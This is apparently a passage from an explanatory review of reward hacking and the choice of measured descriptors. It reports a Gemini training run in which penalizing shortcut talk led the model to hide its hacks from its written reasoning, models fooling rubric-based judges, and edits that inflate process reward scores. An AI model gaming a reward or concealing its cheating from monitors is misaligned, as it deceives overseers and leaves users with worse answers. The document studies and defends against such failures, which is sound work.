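A system can also suppress the sign that a designer measures while continuing the behavior behind it. Google did this to a model by accident. As Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

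| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model hacked 100 of 1,000 tasks at the start, and hacks rose by the same 26%, to 126. These figures would then mean that silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The fall in hacking-related terms makes open hacking look much rarer than it was, perhaps because the model began to describe its hacks more briefly or in other words.

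In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Capping how often the reasoning mentions a shortcut would have had the same flaw, because the Lagrange multiplier falls once the mentions stop, even if the model still takes shortcuts. The descriptor that revealed the problem was measured from the solutions.

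*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evidence for such a decline is stronger if testers look for cheating in the finished work than if they search the model's reasoning for admissions.

### Persuading the judge

When a language model judges answers against a rubric, the model being trained may learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the rubric's criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

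Every 25 training steps, they took the rubric items for which the model had just begun to receive credit and showed the answers to three more capable models. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by the importance of each item:

| Questions | Weak judge, early | Weak judge, late | Strong judge, throughout |
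|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most of the credit that the model gained late in training was for things it hadn't done. The medical result was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Of the wrong credits, 36% were for answers that met only part of a requirement, such as naming a drug but not its dose when the item asked for both. Another 35% were for something that the answer had only implied or had left out. The remaining 29% were for something on the right topic that wasn't what the item required. The two judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

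A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. The three capable models compared medical answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

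The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Tracking answer length and the number of false claims would have caught this. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the imbalance caused the decline, and that their evidence of quality comes from other models, which may miss the same problems as the judges.

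They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rose while the model was really improving. In training with the weak judge, it peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising until near the end.

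*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar split in an 8-billion-parameter model. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Leniency in the training judge could explain why its scores were higher, but not why the stronger judge's scores fell.

Many rubrics repeat generic items such as "well-organized", so a model that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can get credit for that item whenever it appears. One proposed remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the items at each training step, so that no trick earns credit every time. Late in training, ignoring about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. This slowed the gaming but didn't stop it, and the science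 score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

Random removal works less well when several items reward the same quality. If three items all reward good organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar items as a group, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

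Because unknown biases are hard to study, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known ones in a judge's scores in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and separately tracked the score without this bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. One model trained with a bias toward self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bias.

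The model usually found a bias sooner if the feature it favored already tended to appear in good answers. In one setting, self-praise was the slowest to emerge, and its odds of appearing early in training were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. This suggests that the most easily exploited descriptors may be those that look most reasonable beforehand, because they are associated with quality until training starts to reward them. The researchers also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training records. The agent flagged all six exploited runs without access to the judge, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges.

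Adding a second judge helps only if it has different weaknesses from the first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained with the simpler judges eventually scored worse with a separate "gold" judge, while models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with it. *Checking the Checkers* describes those high scores as the result of hacking that had moved to the gold judge, which the models also fooled. One model trained with a reasoning judge won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

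*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. Its method also discards the answers on which judges disagree most, which could remove cases where one judge correctly spotted a danger the others missed. Other researchers work on the rubric instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises rubric items as the model's mistakes are found.

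The learned cost models in Safe RLHF have the same basic weakness, since training can lower the measured cost by finding harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless. The model would then appear to meet a limit on average cost while still giving harmful answers. The experiments above concern rubrics, so they don't show how often this happens with cost models. A developer could test for it in the same way, by having people or independent judges label a sample of answers throughout training and checking whether the share labeled harmful falls along with the measured cost.

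## How the choice of descriptors goes wrong

A system that never games its descriptors can still behave badly if its designer chose the wrong ones. The designer decides what to measure, how finely to divide it and where to set the limits, and can make a mistake at each step. People may also read too much into the results, for instance by treating an archive's coverage as evidence of safety.

### Missing dimensions and coarse cells

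Suppose the delivery robot's operator measures only the share of each trip spent on the footpath. Two routes each spend 20% of the trip there, but one passes a school gate at closing time. Both meet a 20% cap. In an archive, they fall in the same cell, and the search keeps whichever is quicker.

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes the same problem in simulated air hockey, where a robot arm pushes a puck. The usual descriptor is the puck's final position, which directs the search toward every part of the table but not toward different paths to the same spot.

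A designer can also pick the right dimension but divide it too coarsely. If one cell covers footpath shares from 10% to 30%, a route with 11% and a route with 29% compete for the same place. Using the footpath saves time, so the search tends to keep the route with 29%. An operator who reads that cell as "about 20%" will usually get more footpath use than expected. The operator can avoid this by checking each stored solution's exact measurements as well as its cell.

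Finer cells help, but their number grows quickly. The six-legged robot's archive had 15,625 cells with five levels for each leg, and would have had a million with ten. Once cells are narrower than the variation between runs, the cell a solution lands in depends on chance. Extra descriptors also add cells that no solution can fill. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) gives the example of a simulated walker that cannot keep both feet off the ground all the time, and notes that the unreachable share of a grid grows with the number of descriptors. A coverage of 50% could therefore mean that the search missed half of the possible behaviors or that it found them all. Deleting cells that look impossible is risky too, since the robot that crawled on its elbows filled a cell that its makers had ruled out.

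### Limits chosen to fit the results

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1.8% of test answers, and its developer then announces a limit of 2%. The chatbot passes, but the limit hasn't made it safer. If the developer had set the limit at exactly the measured rate, the chatbot would fail a fresh test about half the time.

Measuring before setting a threshold is sometimes reasonable. The proxy points for the dialogue model, for example, came from measurements of quality rather than of what the model could easily achieve.

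Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show how much a threshold can change a result. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a simple rule such as averaging turns the step scores into one score between 0 and 1. Shihab and Afrin edited correct solutions to school mathematics problems so that the final answer became wrong, and looked for edits that raised the score. For one model, the share of problems with a successful edit depended on how large a rise they required:

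| Required rise in score | Problems with a successful edit |
|---|---|
| Any | 16.8% |
| More than 0.01 | 15.0% |
| More than 0.05 | 8.4% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.7% |
| More than 0.2 | 2.8% |

A developer who saw these figures before choosing a threshold could pick one that gave a failure rate of 17% or 3%. For a second model, a threshold of 0.01 would have removed every failure, because no edit raised its score by more than 0.005. Ignoring such small rises may be reasonable, but the developer should decide whether to do so before seeing which model benefits. Shihab and Afrin report the whole curve, so readers can apply their own threshold.

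### Coverage of a convenient space

High coverage may only mean that the designer picked a space that is easy to fill. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) used MAP-Elites to search for varied synthesizer sounds. In one version they sorted the sounds by two standard acoustic measures. In others they used principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many features into the few combinations that vary most.

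| Descriptors | Coverage | Average difference between sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two chosen acoustic measures | 88.6% | 0.148 |
| PCA, fixed | 75.2% | 0.512 |
| PCA, updated during the search | 44.4% | 0.514 |

The version with the highest coverage found the least varied sounds. The comparison may favor PCA somewhat, since the measure of difference seems to use the same kind of sound features that PCA compressed. Still, coverage depends on the descriptor space. When Jónsson and colleagues took the sounds from a fixed-PCA search and sorted the same sounds by the two acoustic measures, coverage fell from 74% to 23%.

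The stakes are higher when the space consists of possible dangers. Developers often hire a red team, a group that tries to make a system fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low. The results depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the share of successful attacks counts as a measurement of safety. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that these shares rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems.

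### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

Shihab and Afrin work out exactly what coverage can guarantee. They define the gain of an edit as

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{original}},\, 0) & \text{if the edit turns a right answer into a wrong one,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the score of the whole solution. They sort edits into 25 cells, by five kinds of edit and five sizes. The kinds are a confident but unjustified conclusion, padding that looks like checking, formal mathematical language, a quiet change to the final number, and repetition of the wrong answer. A cell's severity is the largest gain that any edit in it could achieve.

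They then separate three kinds of coverage:

- A cell is **visited** when the search has scored at least one valid edit in it.
- It is **exploited** when the search has found an edit whose gain exceeds the threshold.
- It is **repaired** when, after retraining, someone has established an upper limit on its severity.

A visited cell with no known exploit may still contain one that the search missed. Training on one exploit also doesn't guarantee that the whole cell is repaired, because other edits in it may still work.

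Suppose a share $\rho$ of the cells is repaired to a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, and no other cell has a severity above $U$ after retraining. Then

$$\text{average severity} \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U.$$

With $\rho = 0.96$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $U = 1$, the average is at most 0.059. This average weights every cell equally, so it applies to someone who lands on a cell at random, but not to an attacker, who will look for the worst cell.

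Coverage below 100%, however high, does not by itself guarantee any improvement in the worst case. Suppose all 25 cells have a severity of 1 and the developer repairs 24 of them perfectly. Coverage is 96%, but the worst remaining severity is still 1. With more cells, coverage can get arbitrarily close to 100% while the worst severity stays at 1.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. After MAP-Elites explored the grid, they set the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167.

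| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining severity | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.002 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 99.8% coverage, the one remaining cell still had a severity of 0.149. The researchers repaired cells by changing a number, so the test checks the arithmetic but not whether real training can repair a cell.

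A guarantee about the worst case needs information about distance. Suppose an audit shows that every attack in a finite set has a gain of at most $\varepsilon$ after repair. Let $r$ be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest audited one, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gain can change with distance. Then

$$\text{worst gain} \;\le\; \varepsilon + L\,r.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, no attack can gain more than 0.12. To use this bound, a developer needs a distance between complete attacks that accounts for the problem as well as the edit, a proven limit on $L$, and a value of $r$ that covers attacks nobody has thought of. These requirements are hard to meet for attacks written in ordinary language.

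Shihab and Afrin tried the formula with rough estimates from a real model, measuring distance only between cells. The result was 0.48 whether they counted the worst 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as audited, because each of those sets left out a whole kind of edit. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25. They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee. Their value of $L$, for example, was the largest they observed, and the true value could be higher.

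### Failures and repairs in real models

The main audit covered the model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The researchers tried 45 edits on each of 107 correctly solved problems. When they averaged the step scores, 44 edits succeeded, in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest increase in score was 0.294. Only one edit succeeded when they used the lowest step score instead.

Padding explains the difference. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.8. Changing the last step to a wrong conclusion lowers its score to 0.4 and the average to 0.7. Adding four harmless "checking" steps that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, above the correct solution's 0.8, but the lowest score stays at 0.4. In a control experiment, padding with no content also worked, so the edits didn't need to be persuasive.

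Using the lowest score is only a partial defense. On a harder set of problems, it still allowed 19 successful edits, though the largest gain in any cell was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for averaging.

A second model, from the RLHFlow project, had exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest gain was only 0.005. Counting exploited cells alone makes it look much worse than the Qwen model, even though its failures were tiny. A third model appeared to have no exploits because the program had failed to read its scores and recorded zeros for everything, so Shihab and Afrin discarded the result.

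They then retrained the Qwen model on exploits from 53 problems and attacked it again on 54 others. The table shows how many of those 54 still had a successful edit for each source of training examples.

| Training examples | Problems with a successful edit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8 | 0.333 |
| Exploits from the MAP-Elites archive | 2–4 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Exploits from random edits, from trying every cell, or only the strongest | 2 | 0.166–0.191 |
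| Ordinary solutions only | 8 | 0.333 |

Training on exploits reduced the failures, but the archive's diversity didn't help, since random exploits worked at least as well. With the same number of attempts, MAP-Elites found exploits in 40% of cells, while trying every cell in turn found them in 48%. That is unsurprising with only 25 cells, and MAP-Elites might do better in a space too large to check completely. Shihab and Afrin claim only that the archive is useful as a record others can audit.

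### Learning descriptors from data

If people choose descriptors badly, a program might learn better ones. AURORA, the method that Grillotti and Cully tested, starts from raw data such as a picture of the robot at the end of a run. An autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer, compresses the data into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. Those few numbers become the descriptor. The search alternates between two phases:

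1. It looks for new behaviors, using the current descriptor to decide which are different enough to keep.
2. It retrains the autoencoder on the data from the stored solutions and recalculates all their descriptors.

Nobody knows in advance how far apart two solutions should be on a learned scale, so AURORA adjusts the minimum distance $d$ automatically:

$$d \leftarrow d\,\big(1 + K(n - n_{\text{target}})\big),$$

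where $n$ is the number of stored solutions. In the experiments $K$ was 0.000005, so an archive of 12,000 with a target of 10,000 raises the minimum distance by 1%. An AURORA archive with 10,000 solutions is therefore no evidence of variety, because the designer chose that number.

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a simulated maze, a six-legged robot and the air-hockey arm. AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as a search that used those positions as its descriptor. It also found variety that final positions don't capture, including more paths for the puck and, when its learned descriptor had more than two numbers, more final orientations for the six-legged robot. In some runs the robot learned to roll onto its back.

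AURORA can recover a dimension that the designer forgot if the data contain it. But an autoencoder learns whatever helps reconstruct the data, which may not be what people care about. In video from a delivery robot, for example, a change in the weather alters far more of the picture than a pedestrian stepping aside.

Retraining during the search can also cause problems. In the maze, AURORA with two learned numbers gave very different descriptors to some robots that had stopped close together. Training a new autoencoder from scratch on the same archive largely fixed this. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) also criticizes AURORA's ability to learn from data that change during the search, and proposes another method that needs no hand-made descriptors. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested whether their automatic descriptors stay similar when the same policy runs again, and found that a few runs were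 enough for a reliable estimate. Stable descriptors reduce the problem of lucky solutions, but they can still measure the wrong thing.

### Learning descriptors from human judgments

People often can't define the variety they want, but they can say which of two things looks more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such judgments to train a descriptor. If a person says that $x_1$ is more like $x_2$ than $x_3$, their method, QDHF, adjusts the descriptors $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ to reduce

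$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is distance. The loss reaches zero once $x_3$ is farther from $x_1$ than $x_2$ is, by a margin of at least $m$. QDHF collects new judgments as the search finds better solutions, updating the descriptor four times in all.

In the robot experiments, a program replaced the human judge and compared the true final positions, so Ding and colleagues could measure the effect of errors in the judgments. The table shows results for a robot arm, where the aim was to reach as many positions as possible.

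| Descriptor | Positions reached at some point | Positions kept in the final archive |
|---|---|---|
| True position | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| QDHF, no wrong judgments | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| QDHF, 5% wrong | 76.9% | 58.7% |
| QDHF, 10% wrong | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| QDHF, 20% wrong | 70.6% | 37.9% |
| AURORA, updated autoencoder | 63.2% | 18.9% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that the proxy problem reappears in the descriptor. With 20% of judgments wrong, the search reached 70.6% of the positions but then discarded nearly half of them, because the learned descriptor treated different positions as duplicates. A descriptor can also separate behaviors that people consider the same, in which case the search fills its archive with meaningless variations. Searching for new descriptor values encourages this, because an error in the descriptor can place a familiar behavior in an empty cell as easily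 as a new behavior can fill one.

An error rate of 20% is plausible. Two raters who each made independent mistakes 20% of the time would agree on 68% of comparisons, about as often as the workers in the Safe RLHF study did. Judging similarity may be easier than their task, and some of their disagreements were probably real differences of opinion. But a single learned descriptor can't match both people when they disagree.

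Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to an image generator, replacing the human judge with DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgments of similarity. In a blind comparison with ordinary generation, 67% of responses rated the QDHF images as more diverse (25% chose the ordinary images), and 58% preferred them (32% preferred the ordinary images). But the QDHF images of a city center showed little visible variety, and the researchers suspect that DreamSim doesn't judge cityscapes well.

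*Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method called DivHF. A judge sees three runs of a robot and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. A network learns descriptors that make these choices likely, using the same kind of formula that links rewards to preferences in RLHF. Here too, a program, not a person, judged the runs. It compared how often each foot touched the ground in 25,000 sets of three runs.

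The next table compares DivHF with an autoencoder trained without any judgments. Accuracy is how often a descriptor identified both pairs correctly, which guessing would do 17% of the time. QD scores are percentages of the true foot-contact descriptor's score.

| Simulated robot | Autoencoder accuracy | DivHF accuracy | Autoencoder QD score | DivHF QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 56% | 29% | 33% |
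| Walker2D | 25% | 66% | 30% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 72% | 3% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 40% | 48% |

Judgments improved the descriptors, and more accurate descriptors generally produced better archives. Ding and colleagues found the same link in QDHF, and suggest checking accuracy on judgments not used in training to see whether enough have been collected. But accuracy is an imperfect guide to archive quality. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF was right only 35% of the time and still reached 54% of the true descriptor's score. This may be because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on runs collected before the search, whereas the search produces new kinds of behavior.

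Even the full version of DivHF reached at most half the score of the true descriptor. In all of these robot tests, a program could calculate the true descriptor. The methods are meant for cases where nobody can write the descriptor down, which makes it much harder to tell whether the learned version is right.

### Safeguards

**Held-out descriptors** are measurements that the developer keeps out of both training and search and uses only to check the result. They were useful in the robot experiments, where the true positions showed how much the learned descriptors had discarded. A held-out descriptor stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between versions of a system.

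A test of whether a repair works on new kinds of attack can turn out to show nothing. Shihab and Afrin planned to leave one kind of edit out of the repair and see whether the repair still protected against it. But every exploit in the training half was of that kind, so there was nothing left to train on. A test with new wording also showed little, because the new wording rarely fooled even the original model. It is still unknown whether their repair protects against a different kind of attack.

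**A fresh search after repair** has the best supporting evidence. Rechecking the old exploits would show only whether the model had learned those examples. The new search found that failures had become rarer on other problems, but the worst remaining one was still more than half as severe as the worst before repair. Because the search used the same 25 cells, it could not find failures outside them.

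**Specification by outsiders** might help with missing dimensions, because people who didn't build a system are less likely to share its developer's assumptions. Who is on a red team affects what it finds, which also suggests that outsiders could help. But none of the experiments above compared descriptors chosen by developers with those chosen by anyone else. Shihab and Afrin designed both the grid and the edits that filled it. Outsiders may also lack the technical knowledge to see where a system is likely to fail, so they would need access to it and to its developers. They should choose their descriptors before seeing the results, or they could pick convenient ones too.

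**Publishing a reason for each threshold** makes it harder for a developer to adjust the threshold to fit the results, especially if the reason is published before testing. Shihab and Afrin fixed the main measures for their repair experiment in advance but did not register them publicly, so readers have to take their word for it. A published reason also lets other people check whether the threshold is sensible. If the delivery robot's operator says footpath use must stay below 20% because complaints rose sharply above that level in a trial, residents can ask to see the complaints. Without that reason, they can't tell whether 20% is sensible.
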